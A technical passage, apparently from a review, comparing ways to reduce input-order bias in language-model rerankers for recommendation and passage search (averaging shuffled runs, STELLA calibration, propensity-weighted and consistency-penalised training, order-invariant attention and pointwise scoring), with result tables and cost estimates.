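Tang and colleagues proved that the combined ranking approaches the true one as the number of shuffled runs grows, provided that every run puts some of the items in the right order and places the rest at random. A model that overrates a famous brand in every order does not meet that condition, and averaging cannot remove the error because shuffling does not change it.

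Averaging a few runs may also help shoppers less than the overall figures suggest. In *One Pass, Any Order*, averaging raised tau between Llama-3.2-3B's film rankings from 0.54 to 0.69, but agreement on the top five did not improve (0.67 before, 0.66 after). Llama's results for books were similar, and Mistral-7B's agreement on the top five rose by only about 0.05 on both datasets. Most of the extra stability was therefore further down the list, where few users look.

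Averaging scores over more runs makes rankings depend less on order, but the improvement is slow. Frohmann and colleagues had Qwen3-4B, a small open model, score pools of 100 passages in ten different orders, 20 passages at a time. Averaging the scores raised nDCG@10 from 0.370 to 0.465, a large gain. Yet two such ten-order averages still disagreed on 18% of pairs, compared with 30% for two single runs. Some of that disagreement comes from changes in the groups, as described earlier.

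### Choosing one item at a time

Another approach is to ask the model for only the best item, remove it from the list, shuffle the rest and repeat until the list is empty. Bito and colleagues introduced a version of this in 2025 and tested it on Llama 3.3 70B. For lists of 30 films, the average tau between rankings from different random orders rose from 0.51 to 0.78, while averaging the rankings from three shuffled lists gave 0.68.

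Choosing one candidate at a time improved the rankings for films but worsened them for books. With 30 films, the share of a user's three favourites that reached the top five rose from 43% to 50%. With 30 books, it fell from 53% to 44%.

The calls have to run one after another because each list depends on the previous choice. Ranking 25 products takes 25 calls, or 24 if the automatic last choice is skipped. The researchers also let the model choose several films per step. Choosing five at a time from a list of 20 takes only four calls, but tau was 0.67, below the 0.72 that averaging achieved with three calls.

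A shop that displays three cameras can stop after three choices. But the model still makes its first choice from the full list in one random order, so the top recommendation should depend on order about as much as before. Most of the gain in tau probably comes from later choices, because the lists are shorter by then and models rank shorter lists more consistently.

### Correcting the answers afterwards

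Calibration adjusts a model's answers to correct for a measured bias, without changing the model itself. Ma, Cheng and colleagues (2023) developed one such method, STELLA, and tested it on GPT-3.5 in *Large Language Models are Not Stable Recommender Systems*.

STELLA starts with a placement test on lists in which the right item is known, and the software records which place the model picks each time. For lists of three cameras, the result might look like this:

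| Place of the right camera | Model picks 1st | Model picks 2nd | Model picks 3rd |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 70% | 20% | 10% |
| 2nd | 40% | 50% | 10% |
| 3rd | 40% | 20% | 40% |

This model favors the first position. If it picks the first camera in a new list, Bayes' rule gives a probability of 0.7 / (0.7 + 0.4 + 0.4), or 47%, that this camera is the right one. If it picks the third, the probability is 0.4 / (0.1 + 0.1 + 0.4), or 67%, because the model seldom picks the third camera by mistake. The software then shuffles the list, queries the model again and updates each camera's probability with the new answer. Once the probabilities stop changing much, it ranks the cameras from most to least probable.

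The table records only where the right item was, so the method assumes that the order of the wrong items hardly matters. Ma and colleagues found some support for this in lists of four items. Moving the right item changed GPT-3.5's accuracy considerably, while rearranging the other three changed it little.

Bito and colleagues compared the three approaches in 2026, after adapting STELLA to full rankings. These are the results for Llama-3.2-3B on lists of 25 MovieLens films:

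| Method | Tau between orders | Hit rate in top five | nDCG@5 | Model calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 0.64 | 55.6% | 0.230 | 1 |
| Average of three orders | 0.75 | 54.8% | 0.226 | 3 |
| One item at a time | 0.83 | 56.3% | 0.232 | 25 |
| STELLA | 0.12 | 59.2% | 0.232 | Up to 10 |

STELLA's call count leaves out the one-off placement test, which can take up to 18,750 calls (150 lists × 25 places × five shuffles for each place).

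STELLA had the highest hit rate for all three models on both datasets, but its rankings were the least stable, probably because each answer concerns only the model's first choice. A film that the model never picks still gains or loses probability depending on where the shuffles put it, so the order of the remaining films is largely luck. STELLA may therefore be better suited to recommending one product than to ranking a whole page.

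STELLA, the correction method mentioned earlier, evened out exposure without making rankings stable. A lottery would do the same, because no position would be at a disadvantage on average, but each seller's result would still depend on the draw.

Lv and colleagues correct a narrower bias, the model's preference for certain list numbers. They measure this preference on a list without content and subtract it from the real scores, with a stronger correction when the model is less certain. The method needs only one extra pass, and on Qwen3-0.6B it matched or beat averaging over ten shuffled lists. On the larger Qwen3-4B, though, Frohmann and colleagues found almost no benefit, with the share of swapped pairs falling from 29.8% to 29.3%. A fixed correction for each number cannot undo effects that depend on which passages come before which.

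### Training with weights and rotated lists

Training a reranker to depend less on order requires extra work once, during fine-tuning, instead of on every query. DebiasFirst, a passage reranker from Qiao and colleagues, combines two changes to ordinary training.

The researchers began by measuring the bias of an existing reranker, First. They took 3,000 lists of 20 passages, shuffled each one ten times, and counted how often First moved a passage from a given input position to a given rank. As a share of all the passages, this count is called the propensity of that move, written ω. During training, each pair of passages in which a should rank above b adds this amount to the loss, the quantity that training tries to reduce:

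w × log(1 + exp(s_b − s_a)) / (ω_a × ω_b).

Here s_a and s_b are the model's scores, and w gives more weight to pairs near the top of the ranking. The loss is large when b has the higher score. Dividing by the propensities gives more weight to moves that the biased reranker rarely makes. Suppose First moves passages to the top rank four times as often from the first input position as from the last. An example whose best passage starts last then counts four times as much as one whose best passage starts first, other things being equal. Shops use the same idea when they divide a product's clicks by the share of shoppers who noticed its position on the page.

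The second change, balanced reordering, shuffles each training list, cuts it into groups and rotates the groups. With six passages in three groups, it produces ABCDEF, CDEFAB and EFABCD, so every passage appears once near the start, once in the middle and once near the end. Random shuffles do not guarantee this balance. A builder could use the same rotation when averaging over several orders, though Qiao and colleagues tested it only for training.

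With passages in random order, either change on its own achieved nearly all of the benefit. In the retriever's order, balanced reordering alone added only 0.3 points, while the weights alone did as well as both changes together:

| Training method | nDCG@10, retriever's order | nDCG@10, random order |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary shuffled lists | 51.6 | 49.8 |
| Balanced reordering | 51.9 | 51.9 |
| Propensity weights | 52.5 | 51.9 |
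| Both | 52.4 | 52.0 |

DebiasFirst does worse than its competitors when the relevant passage is in the first few places, but it does better when the passage is further down the list, and it scores higher on average. Training took about seven hours on four A100 processors, and ranking takes no longer than before. The tests covered only text passages in groups of 20, so the gains may not apply to products or longer lists.

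### Penalising disagreement between orders

A more direct way to train for stability is to show the model the same list in two orders and penalise any difference between its scores. Zhang and colleagues convert the scores for each order into shares that add up to 1, then add this penalty to the usual ranking loss:

p₁ ln(p₁/q₁) + p₂ ln(p₂/q₂) + … + p_K ln(p_K/q_K),

where p is a candidate's share in one order and q its share in the other. If three cameras get 60%, 30% and 10% in one order and 30%, 60% and 10% in the other, the penalty is 0.6 × ln 2 + 0.3 × ln 0.5 + 0, or about 0.21. If the shares are identical, it is zero. A model could also reach zero by giving every camera the same score, which is why the ranking loss has to stay.

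For Llama-3.2-3B on films, reordering the list could lift 12% of irrelevant items into the top five. The penalty cut that share to 0.7%, while training on shuffled lists without the penalty left it at 11.7%. But the penalty also lowered nDCG@10 from 0.829 to 0.777.

That price may be avoidable. Frohmann and colleagues penalised the variance of each passage's score across two orders, and found no loss of quality. These are their results for Qwen3-4B, averaged over 18 document collections:

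| Method | nDCG@10 | Pairs swapped between orders | Passes per query |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 0.370 | 30% | 1 |
| Average of ten orders | 0.465 | 18% | 10 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 0.449 | 21% | 1 |
| Fine-tuning on shuffled lists | 0.455 | 13% | 1 |
| DebiasFirst's method, adapted | 0.454 | 13% | 1 |
| Fine-tuning with the penalty | 0.459 | 8% | 1 |

One pass of the penalised model was more stable than an average over ten passes of the unmodified model, with each pass reading the candidates in a different order. Much of that advantage comes from fine-tuning itself, since the model fine-tuned without the penalty was nearly as stable as the ten-pass average. The penalty accounts for the further drop in instability to 8%, and the same approach lowered instability on all 12 base models the researchers tried. Averaging several passes of the penalised model improved its stability again.

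Several differences between the two studies could explain why they lost different amounts of ranking quality. Judging whether a passage answers a query may depend less on comparison than choosing between films does. Frohmann and colleagues also tuned their training settings on held-out data, while Zhang and colleagues report only one weight for the penalty. A lower weight might have preserved more quality. A builder will probably need to try several weights and measure both stability and nDCG for each.

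Training for stability also takes more computation. Processing two orders roughly doubles the computation in each training step, and the main model took about 90 GPU-hours to train. This training reduces order dependence but may not eliminate it.

### Scoring candidates separately

A guarantee requires a model whose calculation cannot use the order. The order-invariant reranker described earlier blocks attention between candidates and numbers each candidate's tokens as if it came directly after the user's history. With both changes, a candidate's score in *One Pass, Any Order* takes the form

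sᵢ = g(H, cᵢ),

where H is what the system knows about the user and cᵢ is the candidate. The earlier candidates and the item's position, which affect the score in an ordinary model, have disappeared from the formula.

This is also the formula for pointwise scoring. The model reads all the candidates in one call but evaluates each as if it were alone. *One Pass, Any Order* calls the method listwise because training compares the scores of different candidates. During use, the software compares candidates only when it sorts their scores.

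Zhang and colleagues measured what this costs. Each cell below shows nDCG@10, followed by the share of irrelevant items that a reordering could lift into the top five:

| Llama-3.2-3B reranker | MovieLens | Amazon Fashion | Amazon Books |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 0.829; 12% | 0.449; 30% | 0.618; 48% |
| Consistency penalty | 0.777; 0.7% | 0.424; 4.7% | 0.552; 6.7% |
| Order-invariant attention | 0.784; 0% | 0.424; 0.3% | 0.510; 0% |
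| Pointwise | 0.763; 0% | Not tested | Not tested |

Order-invariant attention removed position bias almost completely. Ranking quality fell modestly for films and fashion but much more for books, where nDCG@10 dropped by 17%. *One Pass, Any Order* reports smaller losses on its own book lists, from 0.411 to 0.387 for Llama-3.2-3B and from 0.462 to 0.417 for Mistral-7B. The difference between 0.784 and 0.763 on films more likely comes from differences in training than from the information available, since both versions score a film from the user's history and the film's own text.

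Quality presumably drops because the model can no longer compare items. If a shopper wants the cheapest camera with image stabilisation, a model that is given one camera at a time cannot identify the cheapest, or detect that two of its top three recommendations are nearly the same product. A shop can handle some of these cases with ordinary software, for example by filtering on stabilisation and sorting by price.

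Reading passages together does not improve ranking on every task. Frohmann and colleagues found that a pointwise version of Qwen3-4B ranked passages about as well as the penalised version that read 20 together (0.466 against 0.459, a difference that could be chance). When the task was to find passages that jointly answer a question, reading them together raised nDCG@10 by 0.043. In Gruber's tests of decision models, pointwise and multiple-choice ranking were also about equal for document search. A shop should therefore measure how much ranking quality it would lose on its own products before rejecting a pointwise reranker.

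Pointwise scoring also works with models that reason before they answer. Zheng and colleagues found position bias in DeepSeek-R1, so they had their own model reason about one product at a time. The model compares the product with the user's history, checks its reasoning for mistakes and gives a score, and the software sorts the scores. During training, a reward based on the nDCG of the whole ranking trains the model to produce reasoning that leads to good lists. The method had the best or nearly the best nDCG on three Amazon datasets and a large advertising dataset. But the model writes a separate chain of reasoning for each candidate, so the computation grows quickly with the length of the list.

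Some designs try to keep comparisons while limiting the influence of order. *Self-Calibrated Listwise Reranking with Large Language Models* (Ren, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) describes a reranker that gives all passages the same position numbers and encodes each one separately to produce an independent score. It also produces a comparative score for each passage at the end of the prompt, where the model can use the whole list. In training, the independent scores are used to correct the comparative ones, so that scores from different groups of passages are on the same scale. The software can then sort 100 passages directly, without a sliding window that puts some of them through nine rounds. This removes one source of order dependence, but the final ranking uses the comparative scores, which, unlike those from the fully separate design, are not mathematically guaranteed to be independent of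 order.

### Are order-invariant rerankers in use?

Some companies already run rerankers that score candidates separately, mainly because it saves computing time. *Semantic Search At LinkedIn* (2026) reports that in the company's job and people search, a language model scores hundreds to thousands of candidates for each query. All the prompts for a query begin with the same instructions, query and information about the searcher, so the software can process this text once and reuse it for separate prompts, or pack all the candidates into one prompt and block attention between candidates.

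Scoring candidates separately doesn't have to be slow. A small model with 375 million parameters scored 1,600 candidates per second on one H100 processor, and sharing the text raised that to 2,000, enough for 80 lists of 25 candidates.

According to *From Generation to Scoring* (2026), LinkedIn also blocks attention between items and restarts the position numbers for each item when it uses a model to label content. LinkedIn contributed the method to FlashInfer and SGLang, two open-source programs for running language models, so a shop that runs an open model can adopt it without writing the attention code from scratch. *DuoLM* (2026) uses the two programs in this way for personalised recommendation, and *Decision-Native Recommendation with Large Language Models* (2026) describes a similar design that picks the single best item.

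*LLM-Based Re-Ranking for Real Estate Search* also uses a pointwise reranker, which improved rankings in a live test. The evidence for averaging is weaker. Tang and colleagues noted in 2023 that its value in a working search engine or recommender was still unknown, and the later comparisons described here also used fixed test collections.

### Choosing a remedy

The table converts the results to one measure of stability, the share of item pairs whose relative ranking swaps between two input orders. Each row compares a remedy with the baseline from the same experiment. Rows from different experiments can't be compared directly because their baselines differ too much.

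| Remedy | Test | Pairs swapped, before → after | nDCG, before → after | Calls for 25 items | Access needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of three orders | Films | 18% → 13% | 0.230 → 0.226 | 3, in parallel | Prompts only |
| One item at a time | Films | 18% → 9% | 0.230 → 0.232 | 25, in sequence | Prompts only |
| STELLA | Films | 18% → 44% | 0.230 → 0.232 | Up to 10, plus the placement test | Prompts, and lists with known answers |
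| Subtracting the preference for list numbers | Passages | 30% → 29% | 0.370 → 0.372 | 2 | Output probabilities |
| Propensity weights and balanced reordering | Passages | 21% → 13% | 0.449 → 0.454 | 1 | Training |
| Consistency penalty | Passages | 21% → 8% | 0.449 → 0.459 | 1 | Training |
| Consistency penalty | Films | 8% → 1% | 0.829 → 0.777 | 1 | Training |
| Order-invariant attention | Films | 8% → 0.4% | 0.829 → 0.784 | 1 | Training and the model's code |
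| Pointwise scoring | Films | 8% → 0% | 0.829 → 0.763 | 25, in parallel | Prompts, if the scores are comparable |

A shop that uses a closed model can apply the remedies that require only prompting. Their costs vary widely because every call repeats the instructions and the user's history. Suppose these take up 800 tokens and each of 25 products takes up 40. One ordinary ranking uses 1,800 input tokens, and averaging three rankings uses 5,400. Pointwise scoring uses 21,000. Choosing one item at a time uses about 33,000 for the full ranking, but only 5,280 if the shop stops after three products. These cost differences would be smaller with a provider that charges less for repeated text.

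Of these options, only pointwise scoring removes the effect of order completely. It works well if the closed model returns probabilities or finely graded scores. If many products receive the same grade, the software must break ties without using the input order, or the ranking will depend on that order again. Where comparing products with each other matters, averaging is cheaper and faster than choosing one item at a time. The shop can test a sample of its own lists to see whether averaging makes the top three products more stable.

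Shuffling the list once for every request and then ranking it as usual needs no extra model calls. It does not make any single ranking more reliable, and it discards any useful information in the retriever's order. But over many shoppers, it gives every retrieved product an equal share of the good and bad positions. For a small seller whose products always arrive near the end of the list, that may matter more than a perfectly repeatable ranking.
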